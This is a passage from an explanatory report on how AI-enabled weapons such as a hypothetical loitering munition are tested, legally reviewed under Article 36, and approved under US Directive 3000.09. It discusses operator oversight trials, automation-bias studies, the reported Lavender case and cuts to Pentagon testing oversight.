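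The Department of Defense directive does not specify how low the rate of unintended engagements must be. It defines minimising failure as reducing them "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and sensibly adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The approving official has to choose a figure before the trials start, since the number of trials depends on it.

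### When the trials don't match the war

The bound applies only to the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose they flew all 299 in open country by day, but a fifth of real attacks will take place at dusk. The trials bound the daytime failure rate at 1% but give no bound for dusk, so on the trial data alone the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Testers would not expect the munition to fail every time at dusk, but that expectation rests on engineering judgment, and the test report should say so.

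Testers could instead divide the 299 trials among conditions in proportion to expected use. That would support a claim about the overall rate, but only about sixty trials would take place at dusk, so the bound for dusk alone would be about 5%. A commander planning attacks at dusk needs the bound for dusk. To show a rate below 1% in each of six conditions, testers need 299 trials per condition, or 1,794 in total.

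The netting in the earlier example is a more serious case. If no trial included netted vehicles, the test results don't show how well the weapon works against them, and there is no known amount by which to adjust those results. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, and it requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift after fielding. A unit can use such measures to learn that combat conditions no longer match the trials, but someone still has to run the missing trials.

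### Testing the operator's check

The last stage tests trained operators and the weapon together. Under the manual, testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, recognise unexpected behaviour, and react in time. An operator who presses "confirm" two hundred times in a row has shown very little of these abilities, because the model may have been right every time.

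Testers therefore have to plant errors. In a simulator, they show operators proposed attacks, including some on targets they know are wrong, such as the tractor under a tarpaulin. They mainly measure the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept. They also need to measure the share of correct recommendations that operators reject, because an operator who rejects every attack will catch every error but make the weapon useless.

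The errors planted in the trial must be rare. If half of the proposals are wrong, operators will soon distrust all of them, and the trial will overstate how well they catch errors in service, where they might see one error in fifty. The earlier requirement was that operators stop at least nine in ten attacks on wrong targets. To show this with 95% confidence, a trial with 100 planted errors can allow no more than four misses. At one error in every fifty proposals, the trial needs 5,000 proposals, which sixty operators handling one a minute each would finish in under an hour and a half. It is better to spread the errors over sixty people than to give twenty each to five experts, whose habits would dominate the result.

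Time to intervene runs from when the operator first has a usable picture to when the abort command leaves the console. An average hides the slow cases, so the earlier requirement used the time within which 95 out of 100 operators respond. Testers must also count operators who never send the abort command. If testers leave them out because there is no response time to record, the crew that missed the most errors may appear to be the fastest. The trial should also match the workload of real operations, since an operator watching six munitions has less attention for each.

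Testers can then multiply the model's error rate by the rate at which operators accept its errors. If the model proposes a wrong target in 2% of attacks and operators accept 10% of those errors, 0.2% of attacks go wrong. If operators accept 60%, 1.2% of attacks go wrong, and the human check removes less than half of the errors. Testers must measure the acceptance rate on errors that the model really makes. A blurred shape that fools the model may well fool the operator too, but operators will catch an obvious error planted by a tester, such as a bright red bus.

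### Experiments with AI targeting advice

Published experiments suggest that high acceptance rates are a realistic worry. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or ally. They then saw one again without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their decision. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen.

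Someone who is right 70% of the time, and who gives way in 60% of disagreements with random advice, ends up right in 46% of those disagreements (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The participants were not trained weapon operators, and the task left them unsure of their own memory. The robot's advice was also worthless, whereas deferring to a tool that is usually right can be reasonable. The reversal rates therefore can't be applied directly to a military crew, but they make it hard to assume, without a trial, that an operator will catch the model's errors.

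Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Participants' responses also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. Operators in a weapon trial should therefore get the same briefing as the troops who will use the weapon, including any claim by a company representative that the model is 98% accurate.

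### The reported acceptance of Lavender

The best-known account of an acceptance check on a military AI system concerns Lavender, which Israel reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published the account, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender produced target lists and was not itself a weapon. According to the report, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found it about 90% accurate in identifying members of Hamas, after which the army authorised its sweeping use. At its peak, the system had reportedly marked some 37,000 people.

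The Israeli military denies this and says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. If that is accurate, the military made no acceptance decision of the kind reported.

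If the report is accurate, the sample was large enough to be informative. Its exact size is not public, but suppose it was 300 and the staff judged 270 selections correct. The 95% interval for the true accuracy then runs from about 86% to 93%. Among 37,000 people, between roughly 2,600 and 5,100 would have been wrongly marked, with a central estimate of 3,700. The check would therefore have given fairly firm evidence that the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten. A larger sample would have narrowed the range, but somebody still had to decide that this error rate was tolerable.

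The sample measured how often the system agreed with the staff who did the checking, and they could have shared its mistakes if they relied on the same intelligence. Confirming that a person belongs to Hamas also doesn't establish that he is a lawful target, or that he is in the building when the bomb arrives. The result applies only to the threshold in use at the time. For testing purposes, a looser threshold makes it a new system, even if the code is unchanged. Officers told the two outlets that the number of people marked changed with the threshold the army set, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers.

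The sample also did not test the human check that followed. Some officers said they spent about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Such a check can remove women whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man marked because of his name or because his old phone once belonged to a militant. If most of the errors were men like this, accuracy after the check would have stayed close to 90%. Testers could have measured directly how many errors the officers caught by adding known non-members to the list without telling them.

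### Current US guidance

A programme that followed the Department of Defense manual, which took effect in December 2024, would catch several of these problems. The test plan must set out when and how often developers retrain the model and which tests are repeated afterwards. The programme manager must arrange testers' access to the training data and set the criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. Testers must judge the model together with the rest of the weapon and the people who use it, and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes poor.

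The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the munition's recognition model does. It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. Its procedures would therefore not cover a swarm that learned its tactics in simulated battles or a language model that proposes targets. The directive's general testing rules would still apply to an autonomous weapon built on either kind of AI.

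The Department of Defense has published two guidebooks for the earlier, developmental tests: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), which recommends practices for systems that act without an operator. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools as still emerging, and comprehensive testing as difficult for many AI components.

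It is now less clear how binding the guidance is. In January 2026 Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. Much of the manual is departmental policy, not statute, so the Barrier Removal Board can presumably waive parts of it. The office that oversees responsible use of AI is also thinly staffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

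### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Someone outside the programme has to notice when a test plan is too weak, because the programme manager wants the weapon to pass. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for this purpose in 1983, after troubles with the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York air defence gun. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The director's staff approve test plans and judge the results for programmes on an oversight list. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons also makes the director responsible for overseeing standards for realistic testing, including tests of changes made after the first operational trials.

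On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the office issued its manual on AI, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the civilian positions by unit. They total 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Other accounts start from 126 authorised civilian positions, which makes the cut look deeper. One of the two directorates that closed had handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

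The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, or for programmes in fields they did not know. Defense News reported a particular lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for a munition whose operator depends on a radio link. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the rapid prototyping and fielding route. Staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. The auditors described a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a fielded weapon with such a fault.

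The administration then asked Congress to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Within that total, funding for live-fire tests, which examine how well weapons destroy targets and survive attack, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence budget when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in the summer of 2026.

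The Department of Defense explained the staff cuts in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth later made the wider case for speed, as quoted in Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has merit, because a brigade that waits a year for a better-tested munition fights that year without it, and the services still have their own testers.

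Critics reply that the services' testers belong to the same organisations that want the weapons. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more than the cuts save. That prediction is plausible, though nobody can yet quantify it.

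A letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), makes a stronger argument. It points out that the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the director to carry out the testing office's duties. By May 2026, the department had also given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. By the end of July, the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so outsiders could no longer use the site to see which weapons had tested badly.

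Congress may add to the office's work. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft defence act would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The directive already requires realistic tests for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it is on the oversight list. If a munition isn't on the list, the service has to find its own independent testers to guard the hidden pictures and plant the errors.

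## Legal review of a new AI-enabled weapon

Trials can measure how often the loitering munition picks the wrong vehicle, but legal reviewers must decide whether an army may lawfully use a weapon that makes that many mistakes, and where. The main rule on legal review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so a typical review ends with conditions on use.

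### Who must review, and against which rules

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, but it doesn't specify who must conduct the review. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a state may use a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. Even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could do it, though Buchan doubts that a commander could reach the technical experts needed to review an AI-enabled weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) warns buyers not to rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. The buyer may also plan to use the weapon differently, for example by using a munition on farmland when its first owner cleared it for empty desert.

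The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both review their weapons. US policy has required reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*). The policy's stated aim is to keep weapons consistent with US law and the country's international obligations, which include the law of war whether or not Article 36 applies. A review can reveal a conflict with those obligations before the army buys a weapon in large numbers.

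The United States treats legal review as policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding. Some lawyers find a duty to review weapons in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which nearly every state has accepted and which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields a military AI system without checking that it can be used lawfully. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It would require a check before fielding, but not during early study, and only against the law of war.

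Article 36 covers every rule of international law that applies to the state, including human rights and environmental law, but states differ in how much of this law they consider. Belgium told SIPRI that it considers the right to life, while the United States said that it does not usually consider human rights law. Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate test. If it is, a reviewer might reject a weapon that chooses human targets even though no specific rule forbids it. Buchan reads the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules, and finds that state practice does not support treating it as a separate test.

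### A review of the loitering munition

Suppose the programme office sends a lawyer the munition with its supervised mode, in which it picks its own target inside the operator's box.

The lawyer starts with a technical description of the weapon. In Germany, for example, this covers the intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. For this munition, the file should also give the model's version, the list of targets and the confidence threshold, because the test results apply only to those. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse, which gives a programme office a reason to describe the use narrowly. The lawyer should therefore read the brigade's plans as well as the file. If the brigade plans to use the munition over villages, that is part of its expected use, even if the file lists only open country.

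US lawyers then consider three questions, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The first concerns superfluous injury, meaning wounds or suffering that serve no military purpose. For the munition, this depends mostly on the warhead, and the evidence is ballistic and medical. The recognition model matters little here unless the warhead is lawful against some targets but not others. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which he thinks a reviewer should allow against unoccupied structures or vehicles but not against people. The lawyer would then need tests of whether the software can tell an empty lorry from an occupied one.

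The lawyer must also ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its user cannot direct it at a military target or cannot limit its effects to that target. No treaty sets an error rate above which a weapon is indiscriminate, and for the munition the answer depends heavily on the surroundings. The model in the earlier example detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If operators stop nine in ten of the wrong attacks and none of the right ones, about 0.2% of strikes would hit a civilian vehicle in a box with one civilian vehicle for each armoured one. With fifty civilian vehicles for each armoured one, the same weapon and crew would hit a civilian vehicle in almost 10% of strikes.

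This munition performs well in the first setting, so a lawyer could hardly call it inherently indiscriminate. But an unconditional approval would also cover the second setting. To do the calculation without guessing, the lawyer needs measurements of the model's error rate, the operators' error rate, and the number of civilian vehicles where the brigade expects to fight.

The last question in the US review is whether a treaty specifically prohibits this class of weapon. No treaty in force bans AI in weapons as such, so the lawyer looks at what the munition physically does. This one lands and disarms itself when it loses its link. If the disarming failed and the munition exploded when a farmer picked it up, rules on mines or on explosive remnants of war might apply. The lawyer therefore also needs trial results for the disarming mechanism, which the team that tested target recognition may not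 have collected.

Finally, the reviewer sets conditions on the weapon's use. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. For the munition, the checklist might permit attacks only by day, with the tested version, and where the commander has recent evidence of little civilian traffic.

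A US reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose these conditions alone and can only advise on measures such as training or rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. In the Netherlands, operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence make the conditions binding. Some conditions can also be built into the weapon. Software that prevents it from starting an attack after sunset still works when a tired crew has forgotten the checklist, but software cannot enforce a condition that depends on counting tractors if nobody has seen them.

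### Thin evidence

If all the live trials took place by day, the lawyer should treat the weapon's performance at dusk as unknown, without assuming that it will fail or that it will perform much as it did by day. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he suggests strict limits, such as defensive use only, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If those limits are technically impossible or insufficient, the reviewer may have to find that the state cannot field the weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise want reviews to restrict use wherever a weapon cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with the law.

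Buchan also writes that a model may have separated combatants from civilians very successfully, but that without a technical explanation this could be luck. Requiring an explanation seems too strict for conditions that the testers sampled well, because a long run of independent trials without failures limits the plausible failure rate whether or not anyone understands the model. The explanation matters when someone wants to apply the result to new conditions, for instance to tanks under netting after tests on bare tanks.

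A condition on a weapon's use is a poor remedy if it rules out the job the weapon was bought to do. If the brigade mainly needs to attack at dusk, a "daylight only" condition will either make the munition useless or be ignored. The German procedure addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which the weapon's use would be lawful. A reviewer who asks only whether some lawful use exists will almost always find one, such as attacking a lone tank in a desert.

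The lawyer could also approve the munition for a limited time while testers collect the missing data. Dutch opinions can require another review after a set period. But the missing data may then come from combat. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to collecting data this way in its discussion of targeting software. It argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate a system's effects breaks the law even if no civilian is hurt, and that withdrawing the system afterwards is not a sufficient safeguard. On that view, a temporary approval is defensible only if the munition is used solely in conditions already tested until the new trials are finished.

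Older review practices can miss the problem. The Netherlands told SIPRI that its legal review did not usually cover reliability, because the procurement process already dealt with it. That division works for a rifle that sometimes jams, but an unreliable recognition model may lead a munition to attack a tractor, so its reliability is part of the legal question.

### Software that only recommends targets

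The munition's recognition model clearly needs review, because it is part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a missile's review must include its targeting sensor. It is less clear whether the same model needs review if it runs at headquarters and sends a list of suggested targets to an artillery battery.

The answer depends partly on the term "means of warfare". Lawyers commonly use it for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that software meets this definition if it helps people find targets, but not if it only maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. He would therefore include Lavender and two other Israeli systems: Gospel, which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. In his view, they qualify even though people make the final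 decision. Klaudia Klonowska reached a similar conclusion in 2020 for a different reason. As Buchan summarises her argument, decision-support systems require a review because they are at least *methods* of warfare, meaning established ways of fighting.

US policy is narrower because it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that suggests targets has no such effect by itself. The narrower view makes some sense, because whoever orders the attack must apply the law anyway, and armies use so much software that reviewing all of it would overwhelm a small legal office. A review of a general-purpose program may also reveal little, because the program's lawfulness depends on how a headquarters uses it. *Designing Lawful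 Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says it is unresolved how reviews can cover the manner and context of such use.

The case for review is stronger where operators seldom overrule the software, because most of its errors then lead to attacks, much as they would if the software were part of the weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that an operator who can't see why the software chose a target is applying the law to information he can't check. These systems are already in wide use. According to the same briefing, US forces in the 2026 campaign against Iran reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir and combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

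A legal review of Where's Daddy? could be useful even if the software makes no mistakes, because a system that finds militants at home will tend to find them among relatives and neighbours. Buchan thinks the reviewer should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and remind them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. A lawyer who ended the review after deciding that the software was not a weapon would not give this advice.

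Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, avoids much of the argument over labels with what he calls a functional approach. The reviewer lists what a system does, determines which of those functions international law regulates, and checks whether the system can perform them lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja endorse this approach in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), where they preview good practices they drew up with Copeland, Natalia Jevglevskaja and two others. They warn that an overly legalistic reading of "weapon, means or method" can make reviews less useful. The approach also helps a legal office with limited staff set priorities, for example by reviewing software that identifies targets before software that orders spare parts.

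### Targeting judgments inside the machine

Three rules govern most decisions to attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target or choosing another time.

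Reviewers have traditionally left targeting rules to commanders, who know the situation on the day. The United States told SIPRI that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful. This is reasonable for a rifle, which does not select targets. But when a munition selects one vehicle out of several, its software performs part of the distinction test, and the commander who set the search area may never see the vehicle. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano therefore argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that reviews should include targeting rules wherever an AI system makes such assessments on its own. Copeland's book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* also examines both weapons law and the targeting rules relevant to the autonomous function.

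A reviewer can't judge an attack that hasn't happened. Testers can measure in advance how well a model tells a tank from a tractor, but not whether the loss of a particular farmhouse in an attack on a tank would be excessive, because that depends on what the tank was about to do. So the review has to establish which judgments the machine makes, whether testers have measured how well it makes them, and who makes the others.

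The munition's model chooses the vehicle but doesn't estimate how many people are nearby, so the commander has to judge proportionality for every place in the box where a strike could happen during the order's fifteen minutes. If that is impossible because a market lies in one corner, the commander must draw a smaller box. The model also doesn't recognise surrender. A tank crew that has climbed out with raised hands is protected, but the software treats the tank the same way, so the operator has to notice the surrender within about seven seconds. A reviewer who found this gap could require a clearer image for the operator, or forbid the mode where surrender is likely.

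Buchan keeps more of the traditional division between commander and reviewer. In his account, commanders still apply the three rules, while the reviewer examines whether the weapon makes compliance harder and attaches guidance if it does. In many cases the two approaches would produce the same conditions. They differ most for a weapon that makes the whole judgment without an operator, because guidance is of little help to a commander who has no part in the decision.

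### One review or several

Article 36 lists study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a state cannot put off its review until the weapon is ready. Buchan expects a light review when a state first studies an idea, a more intensive one during development, and a shorter one before the weapon enters service if the earlier answers still hold. An early review takes little work and can change the design. The lawyer who noticed the problem with surrender could ask for a better camera, whereas after production the only options might be to restrict the mode or reject it. But an early review has little evidence to draw on, because the model may not exist yet.

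Australia's 2024 guide calls for review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while they are in service. Buchan thinks the law does not require continuous review, and that only a material change makes an existing weapon "new" again. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a review, since a lawyer can follow a project without writing a formal opinion every month. Goussac and Liivoja recommend that states decide in advance when reviews will take place in accelerated procurement. If the plan doesn't specify when the lawyer receives the test results, the results may arrive after the munition has shipped.

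Companies often hold those results and the expertise to interpret them. Goussac and Liivoja point out that trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep such information from the reviewers, although the state still has the legal duty to conduct the review. If a contract gives testers access to the training data but doesn't mention lawyers, it may need another clause to give the reviewing lawyers access too.

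### What states did in 2017

The compendium by Boulanin and Verbruggen drew on questionnaires sent to nine governments. Some of the procedures it describes have probably changed since it was published.

| State | Formal system or policy since | Reviewer in 2017 | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2002 | Six-member commission, joined by project experts | Advisory, usually followed |
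| Germany | 2015 in its permanent form | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | 1978 | Working group and advisory commission | The minister's decision is binding |
| New Zealand | Not stated | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding |
| Norway | 1994 | Chief of Defence, helped by a committee in difficult cases | Advisory, with significant weight |
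| Sweden | 1974 | Independent delegation chosen by the government | Not legally binding |
| Switzerland | 2007 | Law of Armed Conflict Section | Purchase requires a positive finding |
| United Kingdom | 1998 | Military lawyers, with review by a colleague | Formal written advice |
| United States | 1974 | Authorised lawyers in each military department | No purchase until legal requirements are met |

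These review systems were small. Sweden's delegation, for example, handled two or three reviews a year. Most of the nine states could consult doctors, engineers or weapons specialists, but only the United States mentioned software developers in its answers. Several states could speed up an urgent review. The United States had no fast track for legal reviews, and its faster purchasing procedures still required one.

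No one seems to have published a recent worldwide count. Buchan still cites a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, for the claim that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Even if the number has since doubled, most of the protocol's members have no known system. Some may review weapons without saying so, and others may buy few weapons, but Article 36 does not exempt small buyers.

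### Secrecy

Outsiders can rarely check a review. Buchan notes that states tend to conduct reviews in secret and keep the results confidential, which leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some reviews happen at all. The reviewer usually works for the ministry that wants the weapon. If a lawyer accepted daytime trials as proof of performance at dusk, people outside the ministry might not find out until the munition hit the wrong vehicle.

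The usual argument for keeping legal reviews secret is that publication would expose capabilities, and it is a good argument for AI-enabled weapons. Enemy crews who read that a weapon must not be used to attack at dusk would know to move then, and could use test results for netting to decide what to buy. Reviews may also contain a supplier's trade secrets.

Goussac and Liivoja propose that states disclose their review process but keep the results confidential. A state could publish at what points in a weapon's life it conducts reviews and which standards it applies. Governments have begun to do this. Officials presented their national practices at a Geneva meeting in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These disclosures show other states that a procedure exists, but not whether a lawyer applied it properly to a particular weapon. Publishing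 yearly totals of weapons approved, restricted and rejected would reveal somewhat more at little risk, provided the state reviews enough weapons that the totals don't identify any one of them.

The need to keep secrets from an enemy also doesn't justify withholding the conditions for which a weapon was approved from the state's own troops. In 2017, US review records were classified and generally available only to the office that produced them, although military lawyers often shared them with colleagues. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions and threats for which a weapon had been reviewed. For the munition, the brigade's lawyer needs at least the list of approved conditions and the version number, even if the test data stay secret.

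## Senior approval in the United States

A lawyer who reviews the loitering munition can usually only advise. Officials decide whether to build and field it, and for some autonomous weapons that decision is made by a few top Pentagon officials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out how they decide.

US policy prohibits neither developing nor using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though news reports have sometimes described it as a ban. It also doesn't require a "human in the loop," a phrase that never appears in the policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review or show that the weapon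 is exempt.

### Which weapons need the review

A weapon that has both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous for this purpose. It needs the review unless its intended use falls into one of four categories:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, by intercepting attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers
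- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer that chooses which enemy radar to block

Except in the semi-autonomous category, the targets must also be materiel (equipment, not people). A gun that picks out human intruders at a base's fence would therefore need the review, even with an operator watching it.

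The exemption for weapons that protect crewed ships and staffed bases is easy to justify, because people may die if the weapon can't fire without an order. The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is looser, because nobody is aboard and the directive doesn't require the attack to be fast or massed.

An exempt weapon is excused only from senior approval. It must still allow appropriate human judgment, pass realistic tests and undergo a legal review. The directive does not apply to some equipment, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides manually.

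### Who signs, and what they verify

The armed service sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Before formal development, that under secretary, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must both approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment as the third required approver.

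| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it in the planned use | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and tactics show that they can |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish its attack within the intended limits, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | No separate item |
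| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and the consequences | The safeguards exist, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials have assessed performance, and technicians can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training, clear controls and feedback on the weapon's status |
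| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The reviews before development and before fielding cover most of the same subjects, first as plans and then as results. Limits on time and area, and risks to non-targets, are separate items only in the first review. The officials who approve fielding should ask about both again, because engineers may have replaced the recognition model since then, and the new model may select tractors as targets more often.

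The directive lets the officials decide what error rate is acceptable, but it ties the required standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition that can destroy a bus therefore needs stronger evidence than a drone that throws a net. If the officials approve the munition without recording a figure, nobody can tell later whether they accepted one wrong attack in a hundred or one in a thousand.

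The AI principles date from February 2020 and require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these requirements are concrete enough to check. "Reliable" AI must have explicit, well-defined uses and tests that cover them, and "governable" AI must have a way to switch off a deployed system that does not behave as intended. An official can ask for the list of uses and a demonstration of the switch.

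A working group supports the senior officials. Its members come from the offices of the under secretaries involved, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the Joint Staff. The member from the testing office could point out that nobody flew the munition at dusk, but the cuts to that office may leave this person little time to study the file. The group can also advise a service on whether its weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks.

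### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. If the answer to any of its four screening questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. The table applies these questions to two new designs, a gun like Phalanx on a crewed warship and the loitering munition with its supervised mode.

| Question | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
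|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it meant only for semi-autonomous use? | No, it can fire by itself | No, it picks the vehicle |
| Does it defend people on a platform or installation against fast or massed attack, with an operator supervising and only equipment as targets? | Yes, it shoots down missiles while the crew can halt it | No, it goes out to attack |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with an operator supervising and only equipment as targets? | Not needed | No |
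| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not needed | No, it carries a warhead |
| Result | Exempt | Senior review |

The munition's operator has about seven seconds to stop an attack, but the munition still needs senior review because supervised weapons are exempt only when used for defence. If the army removed the supervised mode and had operators select every vehicle to be attacked, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt. If the army keeps both modes, the review is required even if the brigade expects to use the supervised mode only once a year.

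The gun's exemption depends on how the navy uses it. If the navy moved the gun to an uncrewed ship to defend that ship, it would still be exempt under the category for uncrewed vessels. The gun would need the review if new software took away the crew's ability to stop it.

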